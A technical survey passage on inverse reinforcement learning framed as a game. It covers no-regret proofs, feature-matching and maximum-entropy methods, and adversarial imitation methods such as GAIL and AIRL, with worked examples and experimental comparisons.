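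The learner keeps switching routes even if the reward changes in smaller steps. At $w=0$ both routes give the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's, and a standard solver returns one route or the other. At any other $w$, however small, one route is strictly better and the learner always takes it. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimal policies can vary wildly from round to round in this way and make training unstable.

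### Why no-regret play reaches an equilibrium

The average of the policies is reliable if the reward player uses a no-regret algorithm. This is an online algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. Small gradient steps have this property here because $U$ is linear in $f$. Freund and Schapire introduced the general technique in 1999, and *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) describes it as a no-regret learner playing repeatedly against a best response.

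In each round $t=1,\dots,T$, the reward player's algorithm produces $f_t$, and the policy player answers with a policy $\pi_t$ that is optimal for $f_t$. The reward player's regret is

$$\text{Reg}_T=\max_{f\in R}\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi_t,f)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi_t,f_t).$$

Write $\bar f$ for the average reward and $\bar\pi$ for the mixture that draws one of the $T$ policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Suppose that $R$ is convex, so that it contains $\bar f$. Then

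$$\max_{f}U(\bar\pi,f)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi_t,f_t)+\frac{\text{Reg}_T}{T}\ \le\ \min_{\pi}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi,f_t)+\frac{\text{Reg}_T}{T}=\min_{\pi}U(\pi,\bar f)+\frac{\text{Reg}_T}{T}.$$

The first equality rearranges the definition of regret. The inequality holds because each $\pi_t$ is optimal for its own $f_t$, so no single policy can do better in total over all rounds. Since $U(\bar\pi,\bar f)$ lies between the two ends of the chain, neither player can gain more than $\text{Reg}_T/T$ by changing its choice alone, so $(\bar\pi,\bar f)$ is an approximate equilibrium. The minimum on the right is at most $U(\pi_E,\bar f)=0$, so the mixture's imitation gap is at most $\text{Reg}_T/T$ for every reward in $R$. With gradient steps the regret grows like $\sqrt T$, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

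The proof bounds the average over rounds but not the performance of the last policy, which in the two-route example is as bad as the first, so the unregularized procedure returns a mixture. Averaging the occupancy measures of the $T$ policies gives a single policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does, but those frequencies are hard to compute on a large problem.

Researchers call this arrangement the dual and its reverse the primal. In the primal arrangement, the policy player uses the no-regret algorithm and the reward player gives best responses. The policy then changes slowly while the reward changes abruptly. In the two-route example, $p$ moves gradually towards one half and stays near it while $w$ switches between $-1$ and $1$. The same argument with the roles exchanged bounds the average of $\max_f U(\pi_t,f)$ over the rounds, so for at least one policy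 this maximum is no greater than the average. The learner can find that policy because the reward player computes the maximum in every round.

Both players can also use no-regret algorithms. For this case, *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) splits the total error into the policy player's regret, the reward player's regret and a statistical term for the finite number of demonstrations. Ren and colleagues add that the policy player in the proof above is stronger than necessary. Its policies only have to do as well as the expert on average under the rewards it faces, and need not be optimal for any of them.

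### Projecting onto the expert's feature totals

Before researchers commonly described the problem as a game, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had an algorithm with the same structure. They assume that the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$ for $k$ known features with values between 0 and 1, and unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. As before, $\rho(\pi)$ is the vector of expected feature totals. Their projection method keeps one point $\bar\rho$, the feature totals of the mixture so far, and moves it towards the expert's totals $\rho_E$:

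1. Start from any policy and set $\bar\rho$ to its feature totals.
2. Set $w=\rho_E-\bar\rho$. Stop if the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Run reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy $\pi$ for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, and compute $\rho(\pi)$.
4. Move $\bar\rho$ to the point nearest $\rho_E$ on the line through $\bar\rho$ and $\rho(\pi)$, and return to step 2.

As in the closed-form construction, the final length of $w$ bounds the imitation gap because $w^*$ has length at most 1. In the two-route example, the method needs one round. It starts at route A with totals $(1,0)$, sets $w=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, receives route B with totals $(0,1)$, and finds $\rho_E=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ halfway between the two totals.

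Every round makes progress because the new policy scores at least as well as the expert under $w$. Its feature totals therefore lie level with $\rho_E$ or beyond it in the direction of $w$, and the line towards them passes closer to $\rho_E$ than $\bar\rho$ was. Writing $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, a distance $d$ shrinks to at most

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{kH^2}{kH^2+d^2}}.$$

The shrinkage is fast at first and slow near the end. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) identifies the method as an instance of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to minimize a function over a convex set by stepping towards one corner at a time. In game terms, the policy player plays a best response to the reward, and the reward player responds to the mixture of all policies so far. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) classifies the reward player's strategy as follow-the-leader.

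Abbeel and Ng also give a max-margin version that chooses $w$ so that the expert beats all earlier policies by the largest margin. It solves a quadratic program in each round, and in their tests it converged slightly more slowly than projection. Both versions produce a list of policies, and the engineer can either mix them or inspect them and choose one. A mixture never needs more than $k+1$ policies, since any weighted average of points in $k$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $k+1$ of those points.

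One set of tests used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of cells. The algorithm approached the expert's return with far fewer demonstrations than three simple methods of copying actions. The set-up favoured the algorithm because the reward was exactly linear in the features and the solver was given the transition law. The other tests used a driving simulator in which one of the two researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including deliberately hitting other cars. After 30 rounds for each style, a person picked a policy by inspection, and each policy reproduced its style. Nobody could measure an imitation gap because the demonstrations had no stated reward.

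That experiment shows that a learner can imitate well without recovering the expert's preferences. The careful driver ranked the middle lane above the left one, but the learned weights for the two lanes were almost identical, 0.0078 and 0.0077. The theory guarantees only that the learner's feature totals match the expert's.

### Beating the expert with signed features

Feature matching binds the learner in both directions. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that a learner with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. They change the reward class. The engineer defines every feature so that more of it is better, for instance "not in contact with another car", and the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. The learner then solves

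$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1}\ w\cdot\bigl(\rho(\pi)-\rho_E\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over mixtures of policies.

The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order in which the players move does not affect the value, so we can assume the reward player chooses $w$ first. The optimal policy for $w$ then does at least as well as the expert. The value is positive if some mixture of policies exceeds the expert on every feature, because that mixture is better whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire's algorithm guarantees a return of at least the expert's plus $v^*$, minus an error $\varepsilon$.

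This cannot happen with unsigned weights. If the class contains both a feature and its negative, the reward player can penalize any departure from the expert's total in either direction, and $v^*$ is zero. Syed and Schapire therefore advise including both versions of a feature when its sign is in doubt. The learner then just imitates the expert on that feature.

The reward player updates its weights multiplicatively. All $k$ features start with equal weight. In each round the learner finds a nearly optimal policy $\pi_t$ for the current weights and estimates its feature totals, and then the weight of feature $i$ changes by

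$$W_i\ \leftarrow\ W_i\,\beta^{G_i},\qquad G_i=\frac{1}{4}\Bigl(2+\frac{\rho_i(\pi_t)-\rho_{E,i}}{H}\Bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}}.$$

Since $\beta$ is less than 1, a feature on which the learner is ahead of the expert loses more weight than one on which it is behind. After rescaling, the next reward puts more weight on the features on which the learner is behind. The algorithm outputs an equal mixture of the $T$ policies. At least one of them meets the guarantee by itself, but identifying it would require the true reward. Swamy lists this algorithm as primal, but the 2007 version is dual, because the no-regret algorithm runs over rewards and the policies are best responses.

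Syed and Schapire compared the projection method with the signed method in a small driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures per second. The projection method reproduced both rates exactly, while the signed method drove at medium speed and never hit a car or left the road. Another expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The signed method matched this expert's speed but reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

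These improvements come from the signs the engineer chose, not from the demonstrations. With no expert, the algorithm produced the same medium speed and clean record as it did after training on the bad expert's demonstrations. If a sign is wrong, the true reward lies outside the assumed class and the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if the engineer specifies that speed is always good, the learner could drive fast near a school where the expert slows down, and this would be scored as an improvement.

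### Choosing one policy by its entropy

Many mixtures can match the same feature totals, and feature matching does not favour any of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the totals, which adds no preference beyond those the features require. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When outcomes are random, the method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

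Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, remove that approximation. Causal entropy measures how random each action is given only what has happened so far, so the policy cannot depend on future chance events. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathcal H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi)=\rho_E,\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\Bigr].$$

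Attaching a multiplier $\theta_i$ to each feature constraint gives the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\theta)=\mathcal H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\bigl(\rho(\pi)-\rho_E\bigr).$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. For fixed $\theta$, maximizing $L$ over policies is a reinforcement learning problem with reward $\theta\cdot\phi$ and an entropy bonus. The reward player minimizes $L$ over $\theta$. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) directly writes the problem as such a min-max game, with the entropy added to the learner's return.

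The policy player's problem has an explicit solution, found backwards from the last step. In a state $s$ where the actions have values $Q_h(s,a)$, the policy must maximize

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\bigl(Q_h(s,a)-\log\pi(a)\bigr)=V_h(s)-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{e^{Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)}},$$

with $V_h(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)}$ as before. The last sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. It is zero only for the soft-optimal policy

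$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=e^{Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)},\qquad Q_h(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\mathbb E\bigl[V_{h+1}(s')\bigr].$$

These values include the entropy of later choices. Suppose three routes have the same total reward and two of them begin on the same road. The junction at the end of that road adds $\log 2$ to its value, so the policy takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and each route with probability 1/3. A model that exponentiates ordinary Q-values would give the lone route probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, despite their equal rewards.

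The reward player has to minimize $g(\theta)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\theta)$. This function is convex, as a maximum of functions linear in $\theta$, and its gradient at $\theta$ is $\rho(\pi_\theta)-\rho_E$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy. A descent step is therefore

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta+\eta\,\bigl(\rho_E-\rho(\pi_\theta)\bigr),$$

with step size $\eta$. It raises the weight of each feature that the expert collects more of, and it also raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. At the minimum the totals match, and the imitation gap is zero for every reward linear in the features. The entropy only selects among the policies that match.

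In the two-route example, the soft-optimal policy takes route A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-2w})$, which changes smoothly with $w$. Starting from $w=1$ with $\eta=0.5$, successive rounds give $p=0.88$, 0.78, 0.67 and 0.59, and $p$ converges to 0.5 without averaging. The learned reward also reflects the expert's preference better. If the expert took route A on 70 per cent of trips, the equilibrium of the unregularized game would still be $w=0$, because a mixture of the routes is optimal only when their rewards are equal. The entropy version settles at $w=0.42$, which gives route A the higher reward.

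The constraints must be attainable, but feature totals estimated from a few demonstrations may be impossible to match exactly. The usual remedy is to let the totals differ slightly, which has the same effect as penalizing the absolute size of the weights.

Entropy also lets the method learn from imperfect experts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five noisy 100-step trajectories from a controller trying to make a simulated helicopter hover. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method that searches for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal, produced a poor controller because no such reward existed for those trajectories. The entropy model could match them, and the optimal controller for its learned reward outperformed the demonstrations under the true reward.

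The 2008 study used data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering 100,000 miles on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On withheld trips, the entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route taken, compared with 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. These percentages measure how well each method predicts routes, not how well a learner would drive.

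### How many rounds and demonstrations

The published guarantees differ mainly in how they depend on the number of features $k$. In the table, $H$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. In Syed and Schapire's guarantee, $\varepsilon'$ is at most $\varepsilon/3$ and shrinks further when the solver, the feature estimates or the features themselves are inexact.

| Method | Rounds | Demonstrations | Output |
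|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | of order $\frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{kH}{\varepsilon}$ | $\frac{2kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ | Mixture of at most $k+1$ policies |
| Syed and Schapire | $\frac{9H^2}{2\varepsilon'^2}\ln k$ | $\frac{2H^2}{\varepsilon'^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$ | Equal mixture of all rounds' policies |
| Maximum entropy (2008, 2010) | None stated; convergence follows from convexity | Only the growth with $k$ stated, of order $\log k$ | One stochastic policy |

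The demonstration counts all come from estimating $\rho_E$ by an average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent totals between 0 and $H$ differs from its mean by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\tau^2/H^2}$. Requiring accuracy $\tau$ for all $k$ features at once adds only a term logarithmic in $k$ to the number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's count has an additional factor of $k$ because they control the length of the error vector, which requires each feature to be accurate to within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$. But if the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1, an error of $\tau$ in every feature changes the return by at most $\tau$, so Syed and Schapire believe that their smaller demonstration count also holds for the projection method. The reduction in rounds, from about $k\log k$ to $\log k$, comes from their algorithm itself.

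With $H=100$, $k=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and a target gap of 5, the formulas give about 48,000 demonstrations for Abbeel and Ng, and about 43,000 demonstrations and 37,000 rounds for Syed and Schapire. The 2004 driving experiment used one demonstration and 30 rounds for each style. The bounds cover the worst case over all problems and all rewards in the class, so they are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for planning data collection.

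Much later, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a sharper result for the entropy-regularized game. The squared error in the reward weights and the excess Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories both fall in proportion to $1/n$. The simple averaging argument shows only that errors in the feature totals fall as $1/\sqrt n$.

### A reinforcement learning run in every round

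Every dual method in this family solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in each round, because the next reward depends on the feature totals of a policy that is optimal for the current reward. This takes little computation on a small problem with a known transition law. The maximum causal entropy method makes one backward pass over states and actions to compute the soft values and one forward pass to compute the occupancy measure. But Ziebart and colleagues still restricted their taxi model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths to save time, and Abbeel and Ng had to discretize their driving problem to solve it.

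If the transition law is unknown, the learner has to estimate it or interact with the environment. Syed and Schapire sketch how to estimate it from the demonstrations alone. They trust the estimate only for state-action pairs that the expert visits often, and send every other pair to a state with zero reward. The number of demonstrations needed grows with $|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, so the method is practical only for small tabular problems. A learner that interacts with the environment instead has to explore in every round, which means searching exponentially many paths in the tree-shaped problem.

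The solver does not have to be exact. In Syed and Schapire's bound, using a policy within $\varepsilon_P$ of optimal in each round adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon_P$ to the final guarantee, and these errors do not accumulate over the rounds. But a neural network policy needs a long training run to get that close, and the engineer has no simple way to check whether it has. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) say that a full deep reinforcement learning run in every round requires too many resources for most real-world applications.

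The primal arrangement does not by itself remove the heavy computation. In its standard form, the policy player solves a reinforcement learning problem for the average of all past rewards, which is as large as the problem it replaces. A round takes less computation only if the policy takes a few improvement steps and the reward changes before the policy has finished optimizing. Most later adversarial methods work this way, with a discriminator supplying the reward. According to Diwan and colleagues, these methods lose the steady improvement that full solves guarantee and become harder to tune.

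## Training a discriminator in place of an exact reward search

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's and turns its output into a reward for a single policy step, so it doesn't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derived the method from the maximum causal entropy game by adding a penalty on the reward.

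### From a penalty on rewards to a classifier

With a convex penalty $\psi(f)$ on the reward and a weight $\lambda$ on the policy's entropy, the game becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{f}\ \sum_{s,a}\bigl(d^{\pi_E}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr)f(s,a)-\psi(f)-\lambda\,\mathcal H(\pi),$$

where the occupancy measures are discounted and sum to one. For a fixed policy, the maximum over $f$ depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures, so each choice of penalty amounts to a choice of distance between them. Ho and Ermon prove that minimizing this distance minus the entropy gives the same policy as inverse reinforcement learning followed by a full reinforcement learning run on the reward it finds.

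With no penalty, the learner must reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly. In a large problem most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, and the learner would have to avoid all of them merely because the data are finite. A penalty that is zero for weighted sums of chosen features and infinite for every other reward gives back feature matching, which ignores whatever the features leave out. GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward and depends on the expert's data:

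$$\psi(f)=\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}\bigl[f-\log(1-e^{-f})\bigr].$$

It grows without limit as the reward on expert pairs approaches zero. In the game, its first term cancels the expert's expected reward, and substituting $D=1-e^{-f}$ leaves the reward player with

$$\max_{D}\ \mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that gives each pair a probability $D$ of coming from the expert. The reward is $f=-\log(1-D)$. Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the probability that the pair came from the learner, so a reward formula copied from another paper may need $D$ and $1-D$ swapped.

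The best classifier outputs $D=d^{\pi_E}/(d^{\pi_E}+d^{\pi})$. With this $D$, the objective equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus the constant $2\log 2$. The divergence is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from each measure to their average. It is zero only when the two measures are equal, and it stays finite even if the learner never visits some of the expert's states.

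Suppose the expert's density at some state-action pair is 0.3 and the learner's is 0.1. The discriminator outputs $0.3/0.4=0.75$, and GAIL's reward is $-\log 0.25\approx 1.39$. Many later methods instead use the log-ratio $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is $\log 3\approx 1.1$. Both rewards fall as the learner visits the pair more often. When the densities match at every pair, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so the log-ratio is 0 and GAIL's reward is $\log 2\approx 0.69$.

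Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, using these pairs and the expert's.
3. Compute rewards from the discriminator and take one policy step. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move.

One policy step is enough because, by a standard result, the policy gradient of the maximum over $D$ of the objective equals the policy gradient of the objective with $D$ held at its best value. A small step under the current reward therefore reduces the divergence if the discriminator is close to optimal.

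### A reward that holds only near the current policy

A round now takes one classifier update and one policy update, but the reward is useful only for that policy update. In the two-route example, suppose the learner takes route A on 90 per cent of trips, while the expert takes it on half. The log-ratio reward is $\log(0.5/0.9)\approx-0.59$ on route A and $\log(0.5/0.1)\approx1.61$ on route B. A small policy step on this reward moves the learner towards the expert, but a full reinforcement learning run would bring back the endless switching between routes.

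Once the learner matches the expert, GAIL's discriminator gives the same reward everywhere, and every policy is optimal under it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, so an engineer who changes the robot or the environment has to start again from demonstrations.

Even with shorter rounds, training also still requires a lot of interaction overall. Ho and Ermon needed about as many environment samples as TRPO needs to train the expert from the true reward. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), their method can need as few as 200 expert pairs, taken from four trajectories, on most of the usual simulated robots, but as many as 25 million environment steps.

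GAIL does well with few demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated bodies, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never passed 60 per cent. But each trajectory had been thinned to about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov and colleagues, who kept one step in twenty from each demonstration, explain that this thinning makes the task harder and that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL on full trajectories. GAIL's advantage is therefore likely to be smaller when complete recordings are available.

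### Other discriminators and other divergences

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the form of the discriminator so that a usable reward remains after training. Fu and colleagues set

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The discriminator's log-ratio is then $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the policy maximizes $f$ plus entropy, as in the maximum causal entropy method. At the optimum, $f=\log\pi_E$, which is the expert's soft advantage. This advantage still depends on the dynamics of the training environment, so adversarial inverse reinforcement learning splits $f$ into a reward $g(s)$ and a correction $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ that absorbs the effect of the dynamics. If transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant.

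In one test, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were shrunk and disabled after training. On the altered robot, a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the GAIL policy trained on the original robot. AIRL and GAIL imitated about equally well on the unmodified robots.

Another family of methods keeps the discriminator but changes the formula that turns its output into a reward. Each of the first four formulas in the table minimizes a different $f$-divergence, a distance between distributions that depends on their density ratio. (Here $f$ is a convex function, not the reward.) In the table, $\ell$ is the log-ratio, and the columns give the reward when the expert's density is three times the learner's, equal to it, or one third of it.

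| Reward | Divergence | Ratio 3 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ (GAIL) | Jensen-Shannon | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| $\ell$ (AIRL) | Kullback-Leibler, learner to expert | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| $-\ell e^{\ell}$ (FAIRL) | Kullback-Leibler, expert to learner | −3.30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| $\log D$ | Unnamed | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| $\tfrac12 D(\tanh\ell+1)$ (DAIL) | None | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

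FAIRL rewards the learner for visiting a state-action pair slightly more often than the expert does, and penalizes it steeply for pairs the expert visits more often. The learner should therefore spread out over the expert's distribution and then contract. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues found the last formula by computer search in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025). They had a language model propose and recombine 200 formulas, trained a policy with each, and kept those whose rollouts came closest to the demonstrations.

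Another variant, InfoGAIL, replaces the classifier with a function whose slope is at most 1. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the objective then becomes the Wasserstein distance. This is the original game with the reward restricted to these smooth functions and without GAIL's penalty.

### Oscillation

In an unstable run, the policy's return rises towards the expert's, drops and rises again. This can happen even after the policy reaches the expert's level, as *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) reports for a simulated reaching arm. A single checkpoint may be much worse than the run's average, so an engineer has to evaluate many.

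Luo and colleagues model training as a pair of differential equations, one for the discriminator and one for the policy. They prove that with an entropy bonus the matched state is not an equilibrium, because the reward there is constant and only the bonus acts on the policy, pushing it away from the expert and towards more random actions. The maximum causal entropy game does not have this problem, because its unpenalized reward weights can grow until they offset the bonus. Without the bonus the matched state is an equilibrium, though training may not reach it. The theorem therefore does not explain instability in training without the bonus, which is how Ho and Ermon trained on all but one task.

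C-GAIL reduces oscillation in training by penalizing the discriminator in proportion to $(D-\tfrac12)^2$. The penalty cut the range of oscillation to less than a third on a simulated walker and made training five times as fast on a one-legged hopper. Added to plain GAIL on the four-legged robot, it raised the average return from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with the expert's 2,408. The stability proof covers only one-step episodes and includes a second correction, to the policy's loss, that requires the expert's action probabilities. Luo and colleagues leave that correction out of the working algorithm because those probabilities are what the learner is trying to find.

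### A discriminator that is too accurate or too weak

A large discriminator network can memorize a few hundred expert pairs, and its accuracy then approaches 100 per cent while the policy stops improving. If $D$ is near 0 for everything the learner does, GAIL's reward is also near 0 and doesn't show the policy how to improve. Holding back some demonstrations reveals the problem, because a discriminator that has memorized its training pairs gives much lower scores to expert pairs it has not seen.

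The usual ways to stabilize training limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change between nearby inputs. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss based on the size of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input, and spectral normalization rescales each weight matrix. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2024) instead uses several policy updates for each discriminator update.

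If the discriminator lags behind the policy, its rewards are noisy and the policy learns to exploit its errors. The discriminator then needs more steps per policy update. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, takes several discriminator steps per policy update, trains the discriminator on stored examples from earlier rounds, and clips extreme rewards. An engineer has to find out which network is ahead before changing the ratio of discriminator steps to policy updates.

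### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

GAIL's reward is never negative, so a learner can collect more by staying alive or delaying the end of a task. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends, while the learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. An optimal discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for each step from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

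The reward $\log D$ has the reverse bias. Because it is always negative, the learner can increase its return by ending the episode early. AIRL's log-ratio can take either sign, but most rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognizes the learner. In both cases, the bias makes the learner's episodes differ in length from the expert's.

This bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every pair and gave it no demonstrations. The hopper still reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behaviour cloning, because staying upright was most of the task. Running the method with an untrained discriminator is therefore a useful control.

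The Discriminator-Actor-Critic algorithm fixes this by adding an absorbing state that the learner enters when an episode ends and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's and the learner's data, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. If we pad the episodes in the example to ten steps, the expert spends eight steps in the absorbing state and the learner six, so the discriminator gives that state a reward of $-\log(6/14)\approx0.85$. Without discounting, the expert's path now earns 7.88 and the detour 6.59. With human demonstrations on two simulated robot-arm tasks, GAIL's reward failed completely without the fix, while the full algorithm quickly learned to imitate.

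Discriminator-Actor-Critic reuses old experience to train both the discriminator and the policy, which reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten. As a result, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far, much as Abbeel and Ng's projection method does. In principle, each stored state-action pair needs a weight to correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without the weights.

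### The 2021 ablation and what came after

By 2021 there were dozens of such modifications, and researchers had rarely tested them together. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five with walking or running robots and five with a robotic hand. Each task had 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth pair. They drew all settings at random and, for each option, reported the 95th percentile of performance averaged over training, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

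Some findings supported common practice. The absorbing state was crucial when episodes varied in length, and reusing old experience greatly reduced the number of environment steps. Ho and Ermon had expected pretraining the policy by behaviour cloning to speed up learning significantly, but it helped very little because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly ruined the pretrained policy.

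Other findings were less expected. Spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall, but dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. The four easiest tasks needed no regularizer at all. Without a regularizer, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task.

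AIRL's log-ratio reward worked best with demonstrations from trained policies, while GAIL's reward worked best with human ones. The human operators could stop when they considered the task done, but the learner had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence handles this mismatch better. The evidence comes from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

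Chirra and colleagues' 2025 experiments reproduced the general ranking of reward formulas, including FAIRL's poor results. AIRL was slightly ahead of GAIL on simulated robots with fixed-length episodes but did badly on small arcade games with variable-length episodes, probably because negative rewards encouraged the learner to end the game. The advice on regularizers did not hold for these games. With settings from the 2021 study, GAIL scored 0.32 with spectral normalization and 0.85 with no regularizer, where the expert scores 1.

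The discovered formula, DAIL, scored higher than every older one on the arcade games. It also had a higher mean score on the robots, though its median there was slightly below AIRL's. Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewards that stay between 0 and 1 and vanish for nearly random behaviour. GAIL still scored higher when the discriminator had no regularizer and when it had an entropy bonus. DAIL's reward is never negative either, so it has the same bias towards long episodes. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, so the 2021 warning about human data remains untested.

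### What is proved, and the case for tuned methods

In a finite problem, the penalized game has an equilibrium because the objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, but this does not show that alternating gradient steps on two neural networks will find it. The no-regret proof does not apply either, since neither network is guaranteed to play a best response or have small regret. Luo and colleagues list the earlier results, which show convergence either to a stationary point that need not match the expert, or to the expert but only under strong assumptions such as independent samples with linear dynamics or a strongly concave objective. Some adversarial algorithms have provable guarantees, but they differ from the procedure most engineers run.

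Defenders of adversarial methods rely on experiments. Chirra and colleagues report that these methods often match or beat direct methods that learn a single value function, and adapt more easily to demonstrations without actions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that AIRL's reputation for poor imitation comes from the policy optimizer in the original version. They recommend soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus, but do not claim that the result beats newer methods. Switching to it also makes the learned reward transfer worse, because the entropy term ties the reward to the original dynamics. Orsini and colleagues had found that AIRL's special discriminator worked badly with soft actor-critic, so the benefit of the switch may depend on the extra policy updates per round.

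Orsini and colleagues tuned their settings using the true reward, which an imitation learner does not have. Their results therefore show what adversarial methods can achieve with good settings. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, which limits each reward update to a trusted range, cites high sensitivity to those settings as a reason to abandon adversarial training. Chirra and colleagues' search instead used the Wasserstein distance between the learner's rollouts and the demonstrations, which an engineer can compute without the true reward. However, a policy that differs from the expert in harmless ways will score badly on this measure.

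## Solving for the reward in closed form and searching only over policies

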